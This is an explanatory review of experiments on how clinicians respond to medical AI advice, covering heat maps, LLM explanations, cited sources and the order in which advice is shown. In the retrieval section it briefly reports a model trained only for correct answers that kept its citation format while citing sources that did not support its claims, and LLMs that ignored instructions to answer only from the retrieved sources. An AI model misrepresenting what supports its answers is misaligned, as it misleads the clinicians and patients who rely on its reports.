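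Jabbour and colleagues made the heat maps as obviously wrong as they could, highlighting only irrelevant areas, and expected the clinicians to notice. A real biased model might use signs of both infection and age. Its heat map would then cover parts of the lung as well as the bones, which would be harder to fault. However, the participants were younger than average, answered a web survey, and were not imaging specialists. Radiologists might have understood the heat maps better.

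This kind of bias is much easier to see across many patients than in one. If a hospital tested the model separately on patients over 80, it would find high pneumonia scores in people without pneumonia, even without a heat map. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* similarly recommends comparing the factors behind a model's correct and incorrect predictions, and warns that the two sets may overlap. Where they do, the explanation for a single patient cannot show whether the prediction is correct. Jabbour advised looking for biases before a model goes into use.

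### Reasons in words

A heat map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer, while an LLM can write out an argument. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared the two by having 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with AI advice, accompanied by a written explanation, a heat map, both or neither. Written explanations on their own led to overreliance, and adding a heat map reduced it. Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the answer. Accurate explanations attached to wrong answers misled readers into agreeing, and inaccurate explanations attached to right answers also did harm.

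*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 257 medical students in Wuhan. The paper calls the students' 3,855 decisions diagnostic, but the task was to choose the right medicine from five. Students first divided 100 percentage points among the five options, then saw the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, and divided the points again. GPT-4o was right in 73% of cases. The students averaged 62% in a separate test without AI.

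The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct medicine after the advice.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| All students | Right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| All students | Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

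Overall, explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. Because the AI was right much more often, the net gain was 3.3 points. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports the same numbers of students and decisions but a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would make the net gain only about 1.9. The harm is similar in both versions, but the size of the benefit is less certain.

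The two middle rows at the top of the table cover cases where the student and the AI disagreed and one was right. They resemble the adoption and resistance rates, but they are average probabilities, not shares of cases. Explanations raised the first by about 14 points and lowered the second by about 14, so they improve decisions when the AI could correct the clinician in more cases than it could mislead them. In the earlier example of a thousand cases, it could correct the clinician in 160 and mislead them in 60, a ratio of 2.7. But if losing a correct decision does five times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, the ratio would have to be a little over five for explanations to help, and adding them in that example would do more harm than good.

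The result was worse in a smaller trial of 111 novice medical students. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. AACE Endocrine AI (2026) notes that the effect may be smaller in practice because the trial's explanations were either entirely right or entirely wrong. Practising doctors may also be harder to mislead than students. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that experienced primary care physicians were resilient to wrong advice on skin images even when an LLM explained it.

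### Why wrong explanations persuade

Khanna and colleagues argue that an LLM writes its explanation from the case and its own answer, without access to the correct answer. The text is therefore just as fluent when the LLM is wrong. People judge each other partly by the quality of an explanation, since an unsure colleague tends to hesitate or hedge, and they treat a well-argued paragraph from an LLM as the same kind of evidence.

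Their model of this starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Write *p* for the probability the student first gives to the medicine that the AI then recommends. The AI is right 73% of the time, and the model assumes that its errors fall equally on the four other options, or 6.75% each. After the advice, the probability should be

*p* × 0.73 × *ψ* / [*p* × 0.73 × *ψ* + (1 − *p*) × 0.0675],

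where *ψ* is the extra weight that a persuasive explanation adds. Without an explanation, *ψ* is 1. A student who starts at 30% should then move to 82%. If an explanation doubles the weight, so that *ψ* is 2, the student moves to 90%, and the other four options together drop from 18% to 10%. If the AI is wrong, the correct medicine is one of those four, and its probability falls by almost half.

The students' behaviour roughly fits this account. Khanna and colleagues inferred how accurate each student believed the AI to be from how far the student's judgement shifted. Explanations raised that figure from 84% to 88% when the AI was right and from 76% to 79% when it was wrong, a similar increase in both cases. However, equal persuasiveness is an assumption of the model. The wrong explanations may have contained flaws that the students did not know enough to spot. Better training could help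 in that case, but not if the text itself contained no flaws.

One of the study's examples suggests how an accurate explanation can still support a wrong choice. A 68-year-old man with a past heart attack has high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and LDL cholesterol above the recommended target. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin, which mainly lowers LDL, a 70% chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate, which mainly lowers triglycerides, 30%. It cited the patient's actual test results for both. A student can check each result against the record, but the choice of drug depends on which problem to treat first, and checking the results does not settle that.

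Showing such percentages was supposed to make students more cautious. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points if the advice came with percentages and by 3.1 points if it was a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages make the problem worse, which seems too strong. The difference between the two losses could easily be chance, and without explanations, students who saw percentages did better against wrong advice. Even with an explanation, they assigned the correct medicine 11.6%, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation and no explanation. However, percentages lowered accuracy by three to four points when the AI was right.

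Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI is highly confident, or mainly to less skilled users, who gain most from correction. The first rule would still fail when the AI is confidently wrong. They also expect more capable models to write more persuasive explanations for their wrong answers. Such models should also make fewer errors, so total harm could rise or fall.

### Lists and step-by-step reasoning

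The format of an explanation may matter as much as its presence. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. A control group had no AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief comment on each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The table gives ranges because the study separated cases in which the explanation itself was correct from those in which it was wrong.

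| Format | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists agreed when it was correct | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% | +5.0 points |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% | +2.5 points |
| Step by step | 80% | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% | +12.2 points |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the control group. Spitzer and colleagues say this is because radiologists could inspect the reasoning and reject it when it was flawed. The comparison with the list supports this explanation, but the comparison with the short answer does not, because radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong advice about as often as those who saw almost none. The step-by-step group's advantage over the short-answer group seems to have come from more accurate advice and a greater willingness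 to accept it when it was right.

GPT-4's accuracy differed between the formats, which makes them hard to compare. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the list group 95.8%. Across all the cases, step-by-step reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases in the step-by-step format, five in the short format and seven in the list, so a few unusual cases could have changed the result.

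The list's poor performance is surprising because listing alternatives is a standard way to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. In three of the seven cases where its first item was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages physicians from thinking of others. This could have contributed to errors in the other four cases, where the list omitted the right diagnosis. As in the simulated primary care consultations, some physicians would presumably have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

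### Explanations that radiologists could check

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) cites a survey by Fok and Weld, which found that explanations usually fail to make a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone, except when the explanations help the person verify the AI's answer.

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one BI-RADS category. When the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before choosing a category, they followed wrong suggestions in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heat maps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports.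 When they chose a category first, they changed a correct answer to match a wrong suggestion in 33.9% of readings without heat maps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced radiologists improved most.

The heat maps did not make the radiologists reject the AI's help in general. On mammograms with unaltered suggestions, their accuracy was 90.1% with AI and heat maps, compared with 86.2% without AI.

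These radiologists were in a much better position to check the advice than Jabbour's clinicians. The heat map pointed to an area of the breast, and grading such areas is their daily work, so they could judge for themselves whether it deserved the suggested category. The researchers created the errors by altering the category, which may also have made them easier to spot. If the heat map still reflected the model's original output, it would sometimes have visibly conflicted with the altered category, for instance when a raised category came with a map that highlighted little. When a model makes an error on its own, its heat map would be consistent with that error.

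The order of the sessions is another reason for caution. The radiologists always used heat maps last, at least a month after the previous reading, and no group read with AI a second time without heat maps. By the third session, they knew the mammograms better and had already used a tool that was wrong on almost a third of them. Either could have made them more sceptical of its suggestions. The study also had only six readers at one hospital, so the halving may not hold elsewhere.

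In the larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, heat maps and lists of features, such as the shape, margin and density of a mass, had little effect on whether radiologists followed wrong suggestions. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand around the area most likely to be abnormal. A radiologist who opened one would have seen a sensible location even when the suggested category was wrong, and so would have had no reason to doubt the suggestion.

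## Cited sources in dermatology questions

An LLM's answer and its written explanation come from the same model, so both can be wrong. A physician can check the answer against a cited source, which comes from outside the model. Tools that answer clinical questions from the medical literature have spread quickly. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, one of them, OpenEvidence, had 703,265 active users in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024. About 14% of physicians' questions to it concerned diagnosis. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said that checking an LLM's references gave them a sense of security. That security is justified only if the sources usually support the answers and doctors notice when they don't.

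### From a question to a citation

Chanda and colleagues built a tool called CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant) to study how citations affect physicians who treat skin disease. Like most such tools, it uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and an LLM then writes an answer from them.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. For the experiment with physicians, CORA's library consisted of 72 European guidelines and a dermatology textbook. When a question arrives, one LLM plans the search and retrieves the 50 passages closest in meaning. If it judges that they don't contain enough information, it rewords the search and tries again, for up to three rounds. A ranking model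 then picks the ten best passages. A second LLM receives them with instructions to answer from these passages alone and to provide a list of the ones it used, which becomes the citations.

This process can go wrong even when every document is genuine. The search looks for passages on the same subject as the question, but these may not contain the answer. The second LLM may also answer from what it learned in training, despite its instructions, then list passages that merely cover the topic. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) found this behaviour in a model rewarded only for correct final answers. The model kept the citation format but filled in claims from its training, and 31.8% of its claims had either no citation or none that supported them.

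*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it fits the user's situation. Suppose a tool recommends doxycycline for a pregnant woman with moderate acne and cites a guideline that recommends the drug for moderate acne. The guideline is real and the tool reports it accurately, but the passage is about acne patients in general, and doctors usually avoid doxycycline in pregnancy. A hurried reader could easily mistake the citation for support.

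AI answers to medical questions often cite sources that do not fully support them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven LLMs and found that 50% to 90% of their responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Newer systems still have this problem. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements in its AI-written summaries. One summary included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

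A quote can be genuine without fully supporting the claim it is attached to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 LLMs to back every claim with a word-for-word quote from a clinical guideline. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini did best, at 78.3%. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but didn't mention 12 weeks. Most of the claims that weren't fully supported added details like this. Less often, a model made a recommendation stronger than the source did, applied it to a wider group of patients, or turned an association into a cause.

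A claim without full support may still be true. Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read and found enough evidence to raise its share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. A fully supported claim can also be false, because its source can be outdated or wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the sources supported a Google summary and how accurate it was.

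### What 46 physicians did with the answers

Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries. Three were dermatology residents, and 20 of the others had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions from a pool of 320, mostly about diagnosis and treatment.

For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone. CORA's answer then appeared with its cited passages, and the physician rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. The researchers told physicians to rate this support separately from whether the answer seemed correct. Finally, the physician kept or changed the original choice. CORA gave no written argument, so the passages were the only justification physicians saw. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and highlighted the sentences relevant to the question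 or to any of the possible answers.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. The table shows all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Physicians corrected almost five errors for every correct answer they changed to a wrong one. CORA was right in 171 of the 215 cases physicians first got wrong, and they switched to its answer in 110 of those 171, an adoption rate of 64.3%. CORA was wrong in 48 of the 521 cases they first got right, and they kept their own answer in 31 of those 48, a resistance rate of 64.6%.

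That leaves 17 correct answers lost to wrong advice, although the table shows 23 reversals. In the other six, the physician must have abandoned a correct answer that CORA had confirmed. Chanda and colleagues don't discuss these six. Some physicians may have lost confidence after reading a passage that didn't seem to support the answer, or had second thoughts. Slips could also explain the reversals, since they occurred in only six of the 473 cases in which CORA confirmed a correct answer. Counting all 23 reversals would therefore slightly overstate the harm from wrong advice.

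The same counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. As in the earlier example of a thousand cases, the physicians improved with the tool but would have scored higher by copying it every time, even though they would have lost all 48 of their correct answers in cases that CORA got wrong.

### When a source seemed to support the answer

The physicians' ratings of the passages had a strong relationship with what they did next.

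| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were much more likely to change their answers when they thought a source supported CORA, whether CORA was right or wrong. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched in 77% of cases with apparent support and 34% without it. They gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong in 65% of cases with apparent support and 8% without it.

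The physicians were also poor at recognising sources that did not support CORA's answer. In 23 of the 48 cases where their own first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they judged that at least one source supported CORA. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to the citations making a wrong answer look well founded, not to the physicians' judgement. That seems too generous, because the physicians had been asked whether the text contained enough information to support the answer. Some may have been right that it did, if the text was outdated or described a different kind of patient, but probably not all.

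Physicians still had reason to consider answers that appeared to be supported by the sources. Those answers led them to correct 93 errors and abandon 15 correct answers, so ignoring them would have done more harm than good unless losing a correct answer was more than six times as bad as leaving an error uncorrected. Apparent support was also a useful sign of accuracy. On questions rated by three physicians, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them saw support in the sources, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But apparent support also makes physicians less wary when the answer is wrong.

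### Other explanations for the pattern

Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study rated the sources as supportive or unsupportive themselves, after seeing CORA's answer and just before making their final choice, so the two kinds of source were not assigned at random. Unsure physicians might have read the passages generously and then switched, while confident ones read them sceptically and kept their initial choice. In that case, uncertainty would explain both the rating and the decision, and some of the physicians who switched would have done so without any citation.

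The multiple-choice format makes this more likely. Some of the correct first answers must have been guesses, and physicians had little reason to stick with those. The format also limits what the experiment can show about diagnosis in a clinic, where physicians don't get a short list that is certain to contain the right answer.

Chance is less likely to explain the difference in resistance, even though the two groups contained only 23 and 25 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for resistance is 17.2% to 52.6% with apparent support and 79.2% to 100% without it. The true difference could be much smaller than 57 points, but it is unlikely to be zero. These intervals account for differences between physicians but not between questions. Most questions were answered by three physicians, so a few especially misleading questions could have produced a large share of the losses.

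*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), an experiment with laypeople, gives some evidence that citations directly affect trust. Participants trusted an LLM's answers more when the answers included citations. Randomly chosen citations raised trust only about a third as much, so readers noticed they were worse but still trusted those answers more than answers with none. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Laypeople's trust ratings are limited evidence of whether citations would lead a physician to change a diagnosis.

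The rise in overall accuracy might have come from physicians correcting themselves on a second look rather than from CORA, and the study had no group that reconsidered without CORA. However, in the 44 cases where both the physician and CORA were wrong, no physician found the right answer on the second attempt. Those questions were probably harder, but if a second look alone had corrected many errors, it should have corrected at least a few of these. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from CORA, though the study can't show how much of it required the citations.

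The experiment also used questions that suited the tool. CORA classified its search results as sufficient for only 45.5% of the questions in the full collection, and the researchers drew from those. Physicians in a clinic would also ask questions outside that group, for which the sources are likely to be weaker. On the other hand, the study used Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards. A stronger model would give fewer wrong answers, but the experiment can't show whether physicians would be any better at rejecting them.

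Chanda and colleagues suggest that tools should warn when a search went badly, show whether a source proves the answer or only shares its subject, and require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. The last idea looks doubtful because the physicians in their study already had to rate every source before changing an answer, and they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed supportive. A narrower check might work better. For the acne patient, asking whether the passage covers pregnancy would expose the problem more reliably than asking whether it supports the recommendation. Software can do part of this checking by comparing each claim with its source, as in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, but it would not catch a wrong answer that the source does support.

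### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Other dermatologists have been much harder to persuade. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 24 images of skin lesions to 223 participants with an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology. Participants rated each lesion on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating on the same scale, and could then change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. The researchers had made the AI wrong on five of the images, and it gave no reasons or sources.

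The participants adopted the AI's correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%) and resisted its wrong answer in 487 of 569 (85.6%). Their accuracy rose from about 64% to just 65%, although the AI was right on 79% of the images. More experienced participants trusted the AI less, resisted wrong advice more often, and adopted correct advice less often.

Part of the low adoption rate comes from the scoring. A rating counted as correct only below about 40 for a benign lesion or above 60 for a malignant one. A participant who rated a malignant lesion at 20, saw the AI's rating of 80 and moved halfway would land on 50 and still be wrong. Losing a correct answer was easier, since a small move from 65 to 58 was enough. This may explain why participants lost correct answers in 14.4% of the relevant cases but corrected wrong ones in only 10.0%. But the scoring can't explain most of the reluctance,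 because on average participants moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating.

The contrast with the mostly nurse participants in the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* seems even greater, but the two rates cover different kinds of cases. Küper's dermatologists gave in to wrong advice in 14.4% of the cases in which they had started with the right answer. The nurses and physicians in the pilot accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, but they gave no answer of their own first, so the 50% includes recommendations that matched what they would have thought anyway. The next table counts all cases in all three studies. For the pilot, it treats accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one as a wrong decision.

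| Study | Wrong decision after wrong advice | Wrong decision after right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 61 of 92 (66%) | 67 of 644 (10%) |
| Küper and colleagues | 625 of 1,115 (56%) | 1,251 of 4,237 (30%) |
| Pilot with mostly nurses | 374 of 748 (50%) | 112 of 680 (16%) |

Counted this way, the dermatologists did no better than the pilot's participants when the advice was wrong. In 546 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice, the dermatologists were already wrong before they saw the AI's rating. The comparison is rough, partly because the pilot's participants could avoid an error by rejecting a recommendation without knowing the right diagnosis. But most of the apparent difference in how easily the two groups were misled comes from the studies counting different things.

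Küper's dermatologists ended up wrong in 30% of the cases where the advice was right, nearly twice the share in the pilot, and this difference is harder to dismiss. Expertise probably contributed, because dermatologists judge skin lesions every day, whereas nurses do not usually make primary care diagnoses alone and had more reason to defer. Time pressure was probably not important, since half of the pilot's participants had a 45-second limit and accepted wrong recommendations about as often as the rest. Experience with the tool's errors did not make the pilot's participants noticeably more careful either. They learned after every vignette whether the recommendation had been right, yet accepted 41% of the first wrong recommendations they saw and 50% of wrong recommendations overall, although the vignettes may have differed in difficulty.

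Chanda's physicians adopted correct advice more than six times as often as Küper's. Both groups worked in dermatology, so expertise can't explain the difference. Küper collected her data in 2023, when physicians had less experience with AI, and her slider made partial changes of mind look like refusals. Another difference, in the tasks, may matter more. A number on a slider gives an experienced dermatologist no new reason to see a mole differently, while a textbook passage can supply a fact that a physician had forgotten. If that is why Chanda's physicians were more open to correction, removing the sources would protect them from some wrong answers but also make the right ones much less persuasive.

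## Seeing the AI's answer before or after one's own

The physicians in Chanda's study and the dermatologists in Küper's all gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, an order researchers call human-first. In an AI-first workflow, the clinician sees the AI's answer while still forming a judgement, as when a radiologist opens a mammogram that already has marks on it. Requiring clinicians to judge first is an attractive remedy for automation bias because it doesn't require a better AI. Two recent experiments that compared the orders directly found little difference in average performance, and neither settles what happens when the AI is wrong.

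### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when a first piece of information pulls later judgements towards it. As Rosbach and colleagues describe, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can shift people's estimates in this way.

A suggested diagnosis could have the same effect. A doctor who reads "eczema" before looking at a rash may notice the dry, scaly skin and pay less attention to the ring shape that points to Lyme disease. If the doctor looks first, they may think of Lyme disease, and will then notice that the AI disagrees. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a workflow based on this idea, in which users must give a diagnosis before the AI suggests other conditions to consider.

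Requiring clinicians to answer before they see the AI's diagnosis does not remove anchoring, because they can also anchor on their own first answer. In Küper's study, dermatologists barely shifted their answers towards those of an AI that was right more often than they were. Answering first may therefore lead clinicians to keep wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Twelve skin images in two orders

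Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both orders with 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. Each participant saw 12 images. The lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. The physicians had the much harder task of listing up to three possible diagnoses, most likely first, from a photograph alone, with no patient history. The AI was wrong on two of each lay person's images and on an average of 2.5 of each physician's, or about one in five.

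The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of eight groups, one for each combination of the two orders and four kinds of AI output. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw one of the following: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can process images. Everyone answered twice. Human-first participants answered without the AI and then with it. AI-first participants answered with the AI's output on the screen and could reconsider after it disappeared.

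Without AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. Seeing the AI's output raised this by 21.5 percentage points, to about 33%. It also raised the share of cases in which the right diagnosis was among their three, from 16.1% to about 60%, so many physicians seem to have added the AI's diagnosis to their list without putting it first.

Physicians in the AI-first groups did better on their first answers because they had already seen the AI's. On final answers, human-first physicians scored only 2.0 points lower than AI-first physicians (95% confidence interval: 9.1 points lower to 5.0 points higher). Lay people's final accuracy was also nearly the same in both orders. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either order for its average result, although a fairly large difference remains possible for physicians.

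### Why the physicians seemed hard to mislead

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points, whichever kind of output they saw, and even a fluent explanation did not lower it. Lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6 points when they saw a wrong diagnosis alone and by 21.1 points when it came with a written explanation. The 320 medical students who did the physicians' task relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects physicians because they can check an explanation against what they already know.

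That may be true, but an accuracy of 11.5% cannot fall far. If about half the physicians were in the human-first groups, those groups saw roughly 190 wrong AI diagnoses. At their usual unaided accuracy, the physicians would have started with the right answer in only about 22 of those cases. Physicians who swapped their own wrong diagnosis for the AI's would not have changed the score, even though the new diagnosis might have led to more harmful treatment. The result is therefore weak evidence that physicians would keep a correct diagnosis in a field they know well.

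The evidence that seeing the AI's answer first made physicians more deferential is also weak. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's answer first than when they gave their own first. After adjustment for differences between participants, the gap was 12.1 points (confidence interval −4.4 to 28.6). Among physicians who saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, there was almost no gap.

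The measure works better for the lay people than for the physicians. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a three in four chance of getting every one of the two or three cases with incorrect AI advice wrong. Many physicians may have received the label because the cases were hard.

Descriptions of this result vary in strength. The preprint's abstract reports that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, for physicians as well as lay people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes clinicians as "noticeably more likely to defer". The abstract of the final version in Nature Medicine, listed on Stanford University's *All Publications*, states only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", and this more careful wording fits the numbers best.

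### Six written cases in an hour

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who saw the AI's answer before giving their own with physicians who saw it afterwards. The cases were vignettes that included the patient's history, examination and test results. The 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training, completed up to six cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its conclusions with the physician's, and discuss any differences.

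In the AI-first group, 27 physicians consulted GPT-4 from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first wrote their own answers using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted these answers and the case into GPT-4, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
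| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis, and the next steps, so the scores are not shares of correct diagnoses. The 75% is the AI-second group's own score before they consulted GPT-4, not the score of a separate group of physicians, so part of their improvement to 82% may have come from looking at the case a second time.

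The three-point lead for AI-first could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The lead was larger, at 8.9 points (1.1 to 16), on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which are the parts of the score that matter most to a patient. But this was one of several comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues describe as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

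In the AI-second workflow, GPT-4 received the physician's answers together with the case and, despite its instructions, seems to have anchored on them. In a sample of 58 cases, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. A second opinion that partly repeats the first is less likely to catch an error. A human-first tool could avoid this by analysing the case before it receives the physician's answer. GPT-4 also left out the comparison it was supposed to provide in 10% of AI-second cases.

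When physicians record their own answer before seeing the AI's, researchers can tell whether the AI made it worse. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted GPT-4 and fell in 12. Nearly all the falls were by one point out of four. Nobody can count such losses in the AI-first group because those physicians never recorded what they would have answered alone.

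### How AI-first can win on average and do worse when the AI is wrong

The two workflows can have similar average scores even if clinicians reject wrong advice much more often in one than in the other. In a hypothetical example, an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians who see its answer first accept most of its correct advice but also much of its wrong advice. Those who judge the case first accept slightly less of the correct advice and reject much more of the wrong advice. Their small loss across the 900 cases could offset their larger gain across the other 100.

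| | Cases | Clinicians right, AI-first | Clinicians right, human-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 900 | 810 (90%) | 774 (86%) |
| AI wrong | 100 | 30 (30%) | 50 (50%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 840 (84.0%) | 824 (82.4%) |

Clinicians make 16 more correct diagnoses overall when they see the AI's answer before giving their own rather than after. They make 36 more where the AI is right and 20 fewer where it is wrong. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would show the AI's answer first and might never notice that its clinicians did worse when the AI was wrong.

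The better choice depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm the errors do. In this example, AI-first gains four percentage points when the AI is right and loses 20 when it is wrong, so it produces more correct diagnoses overall only if the AI is right more than five times as often as it is wrong, or in a little over 83% of cases. If the AI were right in 800 of the 1,000 cases, AI-first would gain 32 correct diagnoses and lose 40. Even with the more accurate AI, human-first would be better if losing a correct diagnosis did more than 1.8 times as much harm as correcting an error did good.

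The overall scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues cannot show whether anything like this happened, because the averages could be the same whether the AI-first workflow was better on every kind of case or only on cases where GPT-4 was right.

A study of breast radiologists by Pesapane and colleagues provides some direct evidence on wrong advice. Without heat maps, wrong suggestions swayed the radiologists in about a third of readings, whether they saw the AI's answer before or after forming their own. The AI-first share includes readings in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category anyway, so judging first does not seem to have protected them. With only six radiologists, though, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from judging first.

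### Counting tumour cells against the clock

A clinician can move towards the AI's answer without fully accepting it. This is easiest to measure when the answer is a number, as in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. In that experiment, 28 experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with the AI's figure on the screen. In each round, they saw a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI was a real model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

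The percentage matters because some genetic tests on a tumour need a minimum share of tumour cells. The researchers used a threshold of 25%, which applies to one type of DNA sequencing. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above the threshold, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may receive the wrong treatment.

A common measure of how much people use advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

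The weight given to the AI is 0 if the person ignores it and 1 if they adopt its figure. Suppose that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and that the expert correctly estimates 20% but the AI's figure is 40%. An expert who gives the AI a weight of 0.5 revises the estimate to 30%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. With a weight of 0.2, the revised estimate is 24%, which is still on the right side. A partial shift towards the AI's figure can therefore cause a harmful reversal even though the expert never believed that figure.

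Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimates as a combination of the expert's own first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's estimate, with a weight of 0.44. They interpret this as moderate anchoring. The AI's influence was weaker, but still present, when its estimate was further from the truth than the expert's.

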